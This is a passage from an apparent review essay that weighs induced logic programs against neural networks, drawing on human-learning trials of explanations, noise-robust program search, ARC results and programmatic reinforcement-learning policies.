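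Work in 2026 has extended these results, but limits remain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a network designed as a test case for interpretability methods, but the network has only five layers and was trained on simple stories, so it lacks abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds that researchers can trace fairly small circuits through the ordinary units of existing models without using a replacement model, but a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many units for a person to interpret easily.

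So neural networks can be partly interpreted, and on a narrow task the result can be about as clear as a short program. The words "to the same degree" in the premise are still justified for now, because even the best tools take considerable work to recover a partial account of a large model, while a program's code is available in full without that work. But this comparison is usually between a small program and a very large network. None of the induced programs described so far can answer general questions in English, and a program that could might be as hard to read as Claude 3.5 Haiku. A fair test would compare a program and a network that perform equally well on the same task.

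### From a rule that fits to a cause

All five premises concern what a model computes, but many users want to know why the world behaves as it does. Rudin separates these two questions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. In the data, these patients did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less treatment, and their lower risk would have disappeared.

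The difficulty is worse when several programs fit the same data. Suppose a hospital gave intensive treatment to every pneumonia patient with asthma and to nobody else. A learner could then return either of these rules:

```
low_risk(X) :- asthma(X).
low_risk(X) :- intensive_treatment(X).
```

The two rules cover the same patients and have the same length, so neither the examples nor a preference for short programs gives a reason to choose one over the other. They give different results only for a patient with asthma who receives no intensive treatment, and the records contain no such patient. Both rules are complete and consistent, but only one describes a cause. The claim in Zhang and colleagues' review that ILP can provide a causal interpretation of data is therefore too strong as a general claim.

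Readability still helps, because a doctor who saw the asthma rule would probably object to it. But the doctor would be relying on medical knowledge that the program does not contain, and a reader without that knowledge might learn something false from a clear rule.

Experiments can settle causal questions that records cannot. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied the functions of genes in yeast. Adam represented background knowledge and rival hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would discriminate between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory equipment, and revised the probability of each hypothesis using the results. Explicit hypotheses suit this work because a machine can deduce each one's predictions and look for an experiment where they differ. The causal evidence, however, came from intervening in the yeast. Adam's successor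 Eve, which screened compounds for drug discovery, also chose its own experiments, but it used machine learning and put less emphasis on explicit rival hypotheses.

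## Trials that tested whether people learn from induced programs

Only experiments with people can show whether readers understand an induced program and whether reading it makes them better at the task. Four papers report direct tests, all from a group around Stephen Muggleton at Imperial College London and Ute Schmid at the University of Bamberg. The group also builds and advocates inductive programming systems, but several of its published results are unfavorable to them.

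### Names, invented predicates and recursion

In April 2016, Muggleton and colleagues gave four small programs to cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in Prolog. The programs defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor in a family tree of 17 people, but each used the neutral name p for its main relation. For each program, the students answered seven questions, such as whether p(bill,bob) is true, and tried to give p a meaningful name.

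Muggleton and colleagues varied three things. Some students saw "father", "mother" and ordinary first names, while others saw q1, q2 and two-letter codes. Some had to name p before answering the questions and others afterwards. Every student saw two programs with the invented predicate p1, meaning "parent", and two without it. The researchers analysed results from 78 of the 87 students. They left out three who did not finish and six who answered "don't know" more than half the time, so the scores probably overstate slightly how well the whole class understood the programs.

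Students who saw familiar names had higher average scores on all four programs. The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where it was about 1.6 questions out of seven. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if names had no effect, was 0.03 for grandfather and 0.07 for great-grandparent.

The evidence that invented predicates help is weaker. The invented predicate p1 should have helped most with the great-grandparent program, because it reduces the program's textual complexity from 96 to 24. Students answered about 1.6 more questions correctly with p1, but only if they saw meaningless names and named p afterwards, and even then the p-value was 0.09. On the other programs, p1 helped only sometimes.

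Whether a student could name the relation was a much better guide to the score:

| Program | Named it correctly | Their mean score (out of 7) | Named it wrongly | Their mean score | Mean of all 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

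(The remaining students gave no name.)

Students who had to name p before the questions did no better in general than those who named it afterwards, so naming a relation may not be what makes it easier to use. More likely, people who understand a program can both name it and answer questions about it. Students could also do fairly well without the right name. Those who misnamed great-grandparent still averaged 5.78, and wrong names were often close, such as "grandfather" for grandparent.

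Students scored lowest on ancestor although it is a short program, perhaps because it is recursive. But every student saw the programs in the same order, with ancestor last, so practice may have raised the scores for great-grandparent and tiredness may have lowered those for ancestor. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

### A concept that students could apply but not find

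In December 2016 Muggleton and colleagues tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires people to do better with the machine's result than with its training data alone. They disguised the grandparent task as chemistry. The father and mother facts became two reactions, q1 and q2, between substances with names like ab and ac, and "grandparent" became "exothermic". Students saw 21 observed reactions and ten test results, five positive and five negative. Metagol's answer was the four-clause grandparent program in the new vocabulary, with rules such as

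```
exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y).
```

The participants were 43 undergraduates who knew Prolog, divided at random into two groups. The first group, of 22, studied the examples, tried to write down a rule and took a seven-question test. They then saw Metagol's rules and took an equivalent test. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, saw the rules and took only the second test.

Of the 22 students who worked from examples, 13 attempted a rule and one got it right. Muggleton and colleagues left that student out. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw the rules and 5.24 afterwards (p < 0.001). The group that went straight to the rules averaged 4.33, which did not differ significantly from 5.24.

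The comparison between 1.76 and 4.33 is the cleaner one, because practice on an earlier test cannot explain it. Leaving out the successful student hardly matters, since a perfect score would have raised the 1.76 only to 2.0. The low starting score is a bigger problem. Five questions were true-or-false and two had four possible answers, so guessing every time would average 3. The students who worked from examples averaged less than that, probably because many chose "don't know". Part of the improvement may therefore come from students becoming willing to answer.

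Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, and by Michie's definition it is. But the definition is lenient, because it only requires people to do better than they would by studying the examples alone. The trial did not test other kinds of help, such as a hint or more examples. The result shows that students with training in logic can apply four explicit rules that they could not have found on their own. They would presumably have done equally well if a person had written the rules.

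### The Island Game

In the next trial, Ai and colleagues found that a correct explanation can leave people worse off. They began with ordinary noughts and crosses and tested undergraduates at Imperial College, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Explanations had no consistent effect in any of these samples. The researchers suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and that the pupils were overwhelmed.

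The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The territories correspond to the nine squares, and the islands and resources to the eight lines, but players can no longer see the lines.

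A variant of Metagol called MIPlain learned a strategy in terms of *pairs*. A player has a pair when they hold two territories of a winning set of three and the third is free. In words, the learned rules are:

- To win in one move, take the territory that completes a set.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
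- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it you can make a move of the two-pair kind.

The researchers turned these rules into text and pictures, with some manual adjustment. An explanation might show that the right move creates two pairs and the wrong one doesn't create enough.

Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, five for each length of win. They then trained on nine more positions and finally chose moves in rotated or mirrored versions of the original 15. During training, both groups learned what a pair was and which moves were right, but only one group saw the explanations. The main comparison covered 58 Mechanical Turk workers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

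On one-move wins, the explanations made no difference. On two-move wins, the group with explanations did better after training than the self-study group (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, the two groups started level, but the scores of the group with explanations fell after training (p = 0.005).

The harm is better supported than the benefit. A strict correction for testing three lengths of win would require a p-value below 0.017, and only the result for three-move wins meets that threshold. Both results also come from a subgroup that excludes people who started very well or very badly. Ai and colleagues repeated the trial with students at Bamberg and found no significant effect, but the self-study group had only two people and the other group had seven.

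The people who benefited may not have learned the rule. Another 30 Mechanical Turk workers had to explain some of their moves in writing. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 answers from people who had seen the explanations described the strategy fully and unambiguously, compared with 1 of 33 from the self-study group. For three-move wins, nobody in any group did so.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only within a *cognitive window*, which has two limits. The program must be small enough for people to learn, and using it must take less mental effort than solving the problem with basic knowledge alone. They conjecture that an overly large program does harm and that one that saves no effort brings no benefit.

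For the size limit, Ai and colleagues assumed that people search for rules much as Metagol does, and used the bound on Metagol's hypothesis space, which for this game is 32ⁿ for a program of n clauses. From the written answers, they estimated that the Mechanical Turk workers could manage two clauses, or about a thousand possible programs, and the students four, or about a million. The rule for three-move wins expands to seven clauses, or about 34 billion possible programs.

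The effort limit uses a measure called *cognitive cost*. A variable, "true" and "false" each count as 1. A constant counts as 1 for each character, and a statement counts as 1 plus the total for everything inside its brackets. The cognitive cost of using a program is the total for all the statements a person has to go through to reach an answer.

For example, a position in noughts and crosses can be written as b(x,x,o,e,x,e,o,e,o), where e is an empty square. It costs 10: one for b and nine for the squares. Finding one legal move from this position then costs 34:

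| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Look for a next position S: move(position, S) | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| Find one: move(position, new position) | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| Record success: true | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

Someone who knows only the rules of the game has to imagine a move, the opponent's possible replies and an answer to each reply, and every imagined position adds at least 10 to the cognitive cost. Counting pairs replaces most of this, since the statement that X has two pairs in a given position adds only 1 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 13. The learned rule for one-move wins doesn't reduce the total, because it describes what a player would do anyway. That would explain why showing people the rule didn't help them find those wins.

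The window fits the results, but Ai and colleagues estimated its size limit from the same trial they use it to explain. The window would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the results of a new trial. The cost measure is also crude, because it counts characters in a notation participants never saw and treats counting pairs as a single step. Pairs are hard to spot when the lines are hidden, although the display did highlight the player's own pairs. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to people learning only part of a long rule, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

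### Teaching merging before sorting

If long programs overwhelm people, teaching the programs in parts might help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with a sorting task. Participants saw pictures of fruit with hidden weights and used a balance to compare two at a time. In *merging*, they combined two rows already ordered by weight. They could do this by repeatedly comparing the lightest fruit left in each row and taking the lighter one. *Merge sort* builds on this by treating each fruit as a row of one and merging rows until only one row is left.

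A version of Metagol learned both merging and sorting. Its sorting program has three clauses if it can call the merging program and five if it cannot, so the researchers expected people to find sorting easier if they learned merging first. The trial had four groups, which differed in which task they learned first and whether they received explanations of merging based on the rules Metagol learned. No group received explanations of sorting.

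The score for each answer was Spearman's rank correlation with the correct order,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of fruits and d is how far each one is from its correct place. For six fruits in the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, the squared distances add up to 12 and the score is 0.66. Negative correlations counted as half their size, so that people who sorted in the wrong direction received some credit.

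Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 79 who scored close to the average on a reasoning test. Those who learned merging first sorted better (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and they did not increase the benefit of learning merging first.

Recency is a simpler possible explanation for the effect of order. Everyone took the sorting test at the end. People who had learned merging first took it right after practising sorting, while the others had a merging lesson and test in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that recency effects are hard to exclude, but argue that people also changed their strategies, which better recall would not explain.

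To identify strategies, they compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with the comparisons made by 24 sorting programs. In each group, they then looked at the strategy whose use had grown most between practice and test:

| Group | Strategy | Used it at least once in practice | Used it at least once in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | Quick sort | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
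| Merging first, without explanations | Merge sort | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Sorting first, with explanations | Dictionary sort | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sorting first, without explanations | Insertion sort | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

Quick sort divides the items into those lighter and those heavier than a chosen one, then does the same within each part. Insertion sort puts each new item into its place among those already in order, and dictionary sort finds that place faster by starting from the middle. All the increases except dictionary sort's were statistically significant. Ai and colleagues conclude that people without programming experience rediscovered efficient "divide-and-conquer" methods after first learning to merge. In the group that had also seen explanations, answers that resembled quick sort scored 0.83, against 0.73 for the rest.

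This evidence is weaker than it looks, because practice had four sorting questions and the test had eight. Someone who uses a strategy at random on 16% of questions has a 50% chance of using it at least once in four questions and a 75% chance in eight, without learning anything in between. Merge sort also remained rare, at 10% of test answers in the group where it spread. The largest increase in the table was in insertion sort, among people who had learned sorting first and had seen no explanations.

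### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier trials, researchers had to write templates by hand to turn learned rules into explanations. In 2025 Lun Ai and colleagues, including Muggleton, tried to automate this step. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit whose bulb does not light. The user supplies extra power at a test point and sees whether the bulb lights, which narrows down where the fault is. The best test divides the suspect gates as evenly as possible.

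Hopper, an ILP system that learns from failed programs as Popper does, learned this strategy as five programs, each building on the one before. Two language models for code described the programs in English, and a third model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, summarised the descriptions into explanations. Three models then rated the explanations from 1 to 10. The researchers read the highest-rated quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

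After the lessons, participants chose the most informative first test in 15 problems. To see whether the strategy carried over, the trial used five problems about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. A test's score is the information its result is expected to provide, in bits, as in Chan and Cotterell's algorithm, divided by the most that any test in that problem could be expected to provide. With eight suspects, an even split scores 1, a split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54.

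The analysis covered 144 people recruited through the website Prolific. Of these, 40 studied without explanations, 62 saw explanations from language models and 42 saw short explanations written by experts. The preregistered main tests showed no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

The researchers then looked for effects in subgroups. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those given expert-written explanations did better on circuits than both other groups, by about one standard deviation. The language models' explanations were no better than self-study even in this subgroup. On the other two tasks, the expert-written text had an advantage only in narrower subgroups: slower readers for lists, and faster readers on difficult problems for pipes. Since the advantage appeared among slower readers on one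 task and faster readers on the other, chance is a serious possible explanation. The first problem also appears to have come after the lessons, so the explanations may have affected who did well on it. Muggleton and colleagues present these findings as exploratory, and a new trial is needed to confirm the benefit of expert-written explanations.

The judging models had rated the automated explanations highly. For the Island Game and merging, they also preferred automated explanations to the handwritten templates from the earlier trials, including the one about two pairs that seems to have helped people. These results are a reason not to use model ratings in place of trials with people, but they don't directly compare ratings with learning, because nobody has tested the automated explanations of those two tasks on people, and in the circuit trial the judges used the expert-written texts as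 reference answers.

The judges were told to reward depth, creativity and level of detail, among other qualities, which helps explain the mismatch. For the last lesson, the expert's explanation had 38 words and ended with "choose the test, for which the smaller group is largest". The automated one had more than 300 words and introduced four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder". Muggleton and colleagues suggest that the automated explanation was too complex for the task, in line with the cognitive window.

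Errors in the explanations may also have played a part. The one used in the second lesson seems to contain a mistake. The learned program picks out the gates whose current all flows *through* the test point, while the explanation describes gates that get all their power *from* it. These are different sets of gates, so the trial may have tested an explanation that was faulty as well as long. The judges gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to a different explanation, which DeepSeek R1 wrote without seeing the learned programs. Its method was to count the gates before and after a test point along a single path, which fails in circuits with branches. The researchers did not use it in the trial. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might avoid such errors.

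### Trials by other researchers

The best evidence from outside this group is in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020). The researchers started with planning strategies that a computer had learned by trial and error and that people could not read. Their method, AI-Interpret, groups many examples of what a strategy does and looks for the largest set of groups that a simple rule can describe well. It then learns that rule by program induction, and people receive the rule as a flowchart.

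In three large experiments, each with a different kind of planning problem, the flowcharts significantly improved people's planning and decisions. In a fourth, they helped more than training that gave people feedback on their performance and told them the right decision. Such training is a more demanding comparison than self-study from examples. However, the flowcharts served as decision aids, so the experiments provide better evidence about whether people can follow an induced rule than about what they would remember without it.

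In a smaller study, reported in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people worked out by hand what three models would do to balance a pole on a moving cart. The models were a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network with its weights simplified to make the arithmetic easier. People were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. They also consistently said they would have given up on the full network.

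This comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, because nobody proposes explaining a network by having people do its arithmetic. The study also trained the tree and the list by gradient descent, so its results support readable models in general more than program search. It reports ratings and times rather than how many predictions people got right, and did not test whether they learned anything about balancing a pole.

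Other work compares ways of presenting a single model. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes an experiment in which people see one driving strategy in one of four formats, including a decision tree, an English description and a program of if-else statements, and predict what the car will do. Some researchers avoid running such trials by using substitutes for human judgment. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), for instance, rates models by computable proxies for simulatability. Such measures also need checking against results from people, because language models' ratings predicted learning poorly in the circuit trial.

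No published trial appears to have compared what people learn from an induced program with what they learn from an explanation of a neural network. The claim that people learn better from programs than from networks therefore has no direct experimental support. A fair test would train both systems on the same examples until they were equally accurate, give one group of people the program and another the best available explanation of the network, and then test everyone on new cases without access to either.

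## What symbolic search and gradient descent each do better

Besides readability, the choice between a program and a neural network can depend on how many examples the user has, whether some labels are wrong, and whether the data are photographs or logical facts. These conditions often favour one kind of learner because of how it searches.

### Learning from few examples

In *Can Meta-Interpretive Learning outperform Deep Reinforcement Learning of Evaluable Game strategies?*, Hocquette and Muggleton (2019) compared MIGO, a symbolic learner, with other learners, including Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, and deep Q-learning, which adds a neural network. MIGO uses Metagol to learn rules for winning and drawing. They tested the learners on noughts and crosses and on Hexapawn, in which each side tries to get a pawn across a small board.

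Q-learning stores a number Q(s,a) for each move a in each position s, as an estimate of how well the game will go after that move. When a move leads to a new position s′ and a reward r, the estimate changes:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here max picks the best next move a′, α is the step size and γ reduces the value of later rewards. Each update changes one entry. Over many games, the value of a position spreads back to the positions that lead to it. Q-learning cannot apply what it learns about one position to similar ones, while deep Q-learning can, but only after many games.

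A rule that MIGO learns applies to every position at once. These are its rules for winning in one move and in two, slightly simplified:

```
win_1(A,B) :- move(A,B), won(B).
safe(A,B)  :- move(A,B), not(win_1(B,C)).
win_2(A,B) :- safe(A,B), not(safe(B,C)).
```

A and B are the positions before and after a move. MIGO invented the middle relation and labelled it win_2_1_1, but "safe" is a more readable name. A move is safe if the other player cannot win on the next move. A player wins in two moves by making a safe move that leaves the opponent with no safe move.

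Hocquette and Muggleton scored each learner by its *regret*, the difference between its actual result and the result of perfect play from the same starting position. Losing a winnable game adds 2 points of regret, and drawing it adds 1. MIGO had less total regret than every rival in both games. Rules it had learned in 200 games of noughts and crosses also helped it learn Hexapawn on a larger board.

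However, MIGO assumes that its opponent never makes a mistake. A player's prospects can never improve against such an opponent, so if MIGO wins, all its moves must have been right, and it can use each one as a positive example. Perfect opponents exist only for small games. MIGO's background knowledge also included the legal moves and tests for won and drawn positions. An ordinary search program with that knowledge plays noughts and crosses perfectly without any training, whereas Q-learning could not use the rules to look ahead. The deep Q-learner ran with the default settings of a public code example, tuned for noughts and crosses and not for Hexapawn. The result is therefore good evidence that a learner needs few games when it knows the rules and has suitable templates, but weaker evidence that programs in general need fewer examples than networks.

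### Wrong labels

The original Popper looks for a program that covers every positive example and no negative one, so a single wrong label can make it learn a wrong program. In the family of nine, with parent in the background knowledge and at most three variables in a rule, if someone records (a,b) as a positive example of grandparent although a is b's father, the correct rule misses one of eight positive examples. The smallest program that fits perfectly then needs an extra rule, such as one that makes every father a grandparent of his own children.

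The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle offers a way out. It favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the hypothesis and its exceptions. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, built this into a version of Popper called MaxSynth, which minimises

cost = literals + false negatives + false positives

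For the mislabelled family, the costs are

| Program | Literals | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (nobody is a grandparent) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| A parent of a parent | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A parent of a parent, or a father | 5 | 0 | 5 |

MaxSynth would return the correct rule and treat (a,b) as an error. The extra rule would lengthen the program by two literals, so it would be worth adding only if it corrected more than two examples.

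Popper's pruning also has to change. If a program covers a negative example, Popper discards all its generalisations, which may include the right program if that example is mislabelled. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) relaxed this pruning in Noisy Popper, which handled noise better than Popper but ran more slowly. MaxSynth uses similar constraints that compare a program's size with the number of examples it covers. For example, if a program covers only three positive examples, MaxSynth discards any specialisation with more than three literals, because its literals would outnumber the positive examples it could cover. On one task with 10% wrong labels, these constraints reduced the number of programs tested from 21,025 to 136.

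Hocquette and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels at random and measured accuracy on new examples:

| Task | Wrong labels | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of rock-paper-scissors | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 20% | 100% | 59% | 50% |
| Dropping the first k items of a list | 0% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| | 20% | 100% | 54% | 50% |
| Rules of a game called "minimal decay" | 0% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
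| | 20% | 58% | 68% | 73% |

MaxSynth did significantly better than Popper on 25 of 42 tasks and worse on four. It failed on the minimal decay task, where the correct program has 11 literals. MaxSynth instead found a program with five literals that missed two positive examples. This program scored better because its literals and missed examples add up to only 7. The data contained no errors, so the two examples it missed were correct.

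MDL scoring therefore needs enough examples to justify a long rule. Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, tested seven scoring functions on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. MDL did best when a task had more than 100 positive examples and did poorly when it had fewer than 10. In one task about a university department, the program with the fewest errors had five literals and covered five positive and two negative examples. Its literals and false positives added up to seven, more than the five errors it would save, so MDL preferred the empty program. Averaged over all domains, minimising errors gave 88% accuracy and MDL gave 83%.

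The same study is relevant to Domingos's objection to Occam's razor. When several programs made equally few errors, choosing the shortest improved accuracy on artificial tasks, whose designers often had a simple rule in mind. On real-world data it made no significant difference overall, and on the Alzheimer's drug tasks it lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. Users may still want the shortest program because it is easier to read.

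Other methods let the user describe the errors in advance. The method in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) accepts a prior belief about how many labels are wrong. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (Handa, 2021) shows that the chance of recovering the right program depends on how well the scoring rule matches the process that corrupted the data, and gives conditions under which more data makes recovery more likely.

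A neural network can tolerate wrong labels without a special scoring rule. Its loss is a sum over all the examples, so one error among thousands changes the weights only slightly, though a large network can memorise wrong labels if it trains for long enough. The experiments above show that ILP can handle noise, contrary to a common criticism, but they don't show whether it does so as well as a neural network, because none of them included one.

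### Writing a program or predicting the answer

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle typically has two to five example pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used ARC to compare two ways of answering. In *induction*, a model writes a Python function that turns the example inputs into their outputs, then runs it on the new grid. In *transduction*, a model predicts the new output directly. Li and colleagues trained the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both, largely on the same artificial puzzles. Because both learners are neural networks, the comparison isolates the effect of writing a program.

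On 400 test puzzles, with two guesses each, the results were

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Induction, with 20,000 programs per puzzle | 38.0% |
| Transduction | 29.1% |
| Transduction with extra training on each puzzle and a vote over altered versions | 43.0% |
| Induction, then transduction if no program fits | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

The combination did so much better because the two methods solved different puzzles. In smaller tests, each method failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved, and this held when Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points. Programs did better at counting and at combining several ideas, while direct prediction did better at judgments of shape, such as whether an object is more horizontal than vertical. The combination also relies on the fact that a program can be checked against the examples,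 whereas a direct prediction can't. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave a wrong answer on the new grid.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports the same pattern in the ARC contest, where the best entries that used only one method scored about 40% and all the top scores came from entries that combined methods.

The experiment also complicates the claim that programs need fewer examples. The transduction model coped with the handful of examples in each puzzle, but it had already trained on as many as 400,000 artificial puzzles, which a language model had produced by varying about 160 handwritten programs. Li and colleagues argue that the 160 programs are the real training data. They are a fair measure of the human effort on ARC, but Llama had trained on a huge amount of text and code before that. A network with general knowledge from earlier training can learn a new task from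 very few examples, so the advantage of symbolic search is clearest against networks without that training.

In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest's Grand Prize with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%, and four teams passed 85% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

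One top-ranked entry still relied on programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system in which several copies of a language model write and test programs separately, and a further step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. It scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.

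ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Frieder's system tests guesses about the rules with short series of moves, then records which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. This resembles Popper's record of failures, except that a language model writes the notes to files. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

Test conditions can affect scores more than the method does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard set-up, while an October 2026 article in EconoTimes reports 99.9% for the same model in a different set-up. That gap is far larger than the 2024 gap between induction and transduction. Leaderboards therefore no longer give a clean comparison of the two methods, and the best controlled evidence remains the 2024 experiment with a small model.

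### Images, sound and text

An ILP system reasons about facts, so someone has to turn a photograph into facts before the system can use it. In Hocquette and Cropper's study, the tasks about photographs used descriptions of the images, with 321 relations and 65,762 facts per task. None of the study's 25 domains used raw pixels or sound as input.

Treating each pixel as a fact helps a learner little, because a single pixel gives almost no evidence of whether a picture contains a dog, and a small shift of the camera changes thousands of pixels. A neural network suits this problem because it can give each of many weak clues a small weight and add them up, and gradient descent can adjust all the weights together. A rule with a few exact conditions can use only a few of the clues. Speech and ordinary prose raise the same difficulty, since the sound of a word varies with the speaker and the meaning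 of a sentence depends on its context.

Neural learning's clearest advantage is in perception, as advocates of inductive programming generally concede. They usually propose using a neural network for perception and a program for reasoning.

### The cost of a longer program

The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length, as the earlier bound for Metagol shows. Gradient descent avoids this because it always has a direction to move in. Back-propagation computes that direction with roughly as much work as running the network a few times, so doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the work per step. Symbolic search has no gradient to follow. Replacing "father" with "mother" in a rule can change every answer, and the size of the error does not indicate which word to replace.

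In Li and colleagues' experiments, induction solved 38% of the test puzzles when it could search 20,000 programs per puzzle, but only 14% when it could search a few hundred. Transduction, which predicts the output directly, solved about 32% in the version with less computation, so it would have been the better choice for a user with little computing time.

Some researchers have tried to make the space of possible programs smoother to search. A system called LEAPS trains a neural network to represent programs as lists of numbers, so that programs with similar behaviour have similar lists, and then searches among the lists. In theory this should be easier, but *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) reports that simple hill climbing on the programs themselves, which repeatedly makes a small change and keeps it if the score improves, did better than both LEAPS and its successor.

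Symbolic systems have also become better at finding long programs by assembling them from parts. *Learning Big Logical Rules by Joining Small Rules* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) reports rules with more than 100 literals, whereas older systems could manage only a few conditions. Such rules are still tiny beside a network with billions of weights, and few people would want to read one.

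A learned program can be slow to run as well as slow to find. MIGO's rules check a move by looking ahead through the possible replies, and there are more of these on a larger board. The average computing time per game was

| Learner | Hexapawn, 3 × 3 | Hexapawn, 4 × 4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIGO | 0.003 s | 3.9 s | 1,300 times |
| Q-learning | 0.0019 s | 0.27 s | 140 times |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.017 s | 0.21 s | 12 times |

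MIGO needed fewer games, but by the 4 × 4 board each game took it more than ten times as long as its rivals.

### Outside the training range

Igor2's Tower of Hanoi program works for any number of discs, although Igor2 was given examples with only one, two and three. Advocates often present this as a general advantage of programs. Researchers have tested the claim most thoroughly in reinforcement learning, where the rule a learner uses to choose its actions, called its *policy*, can be a network or a program.

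Several early papers reported that programs did much better than neural policies in unfamiliar conditions. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, a neural policy crashed significantly more often than programs did on tracks not used in training, though the programs also had much room for improvement. Other papers reported similar results for robots on a grid and for a car leaving a parking space.

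Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) reran these tests in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* to see whether the networks had had a fair chance. Co-author Levi Lelis has worked extensively on programmatic policies, so the criticism comes from within the field.

**Racing.** Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. The original reward for each moment of driving was

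V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The leftmost term rewards speed along the track, and the other two punish drifting. Rajabpour and colleagues halved the leftmost term, which made the network more cautious. The lap times, in minutes and seconds, were

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
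|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13 finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4 finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4 finished) |

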